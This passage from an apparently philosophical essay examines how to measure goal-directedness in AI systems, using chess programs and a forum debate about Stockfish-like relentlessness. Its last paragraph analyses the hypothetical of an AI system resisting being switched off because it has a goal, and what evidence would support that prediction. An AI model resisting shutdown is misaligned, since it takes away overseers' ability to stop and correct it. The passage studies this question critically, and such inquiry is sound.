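The argument from Dennett is harder to answer, because MacDermott and colleagues' score does depend on which outcomes, options and situations someone chose to include. But a measurement can depend on a choice and still be objective once the choice is made. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but two people with the same ruler will get roughly the same answer. Similarly, once we have specified the candidate goals and the situations, we don't get to choose which goal best predicts the system's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a statement such as "this model's goal-directedness is 0.49" means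 little without those details.

They are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. They themselves propose putting AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and looking for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goals are. This would help find dangers that nobody thought to test for. But to decide whether a system has persisted, we have to know what it has persisted in, so we seem to need a description of its goal after all.

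### Chess programs and goal-like behaviour

A system may behave as if it had a goal without forming anything we would call an intention. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post, argues against attributing goals to such systems. After training, a chess program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't know that the positions it receives come from the same game, and it doesn't object if its opponent makes an illegal move. It also doesn't set traps for weak players or look for more games to win.

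Some of these points are weaker than others. The program may have acquired its dispositions in training, and they can remain after the rewards stop. Memory isn't necessary either, since a guard who forgot each gust once it passed could still have the goal of keeping his door shut if his orders were on the wall. The program's indifference to illegal moves and to further games is better evidence, because someone who wanted to win would care about both. But it counts only against the goal of winning games in the world, and the program might still have the narrower goal of reaching a winning position by legal moves.

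The guarantee test gives different results for different programs. Suppose we change the rules so that White wins whatever happens. A program that searches for moves under the new rules will rate them all equally, so nothing will favour its old choices. A network that has only learnt which move to make in each position will play exactly as before. The two might be equally hard to beat in ordinary games, and assuming that they are trying to win might predict their play equally well, but only the searching program chooses its moves for the sake of the result. Even that program has little resembling an intention in Núñez's sense, since it looks for means but has no other ends to weigh against winning.

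People who talk about a chess program's goal are often interested in how hard the program is to stop. A commenter replying to *Chess bots do not have goals* says the worry is that a much more capable AI would be as relentless in the real world as the chess program Stockfish is on the board, and that nobody is claiming a chess program will try to win outside chess. Whether the system forms intentions hardly matters to this worry, because an opponent will lose to Stockfish either way. The reply in the thread is that all AI systems train in environments narrower than the real world, so relentlessness in training might not carry over.

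Both sides could agree on how Stockfish plays, but they disagree about what else we may infer from calling winning its goal. Suppose someone predicts that a system will resist being switched off *because* it has a goal. The system's success at its usual task is poor evidence for this, since a chess program plays very well and does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. The prediction is more reasonable if the system has already found new ways around unfamiliar obstacles to the same outcome, and stops once it has reached that outcome.
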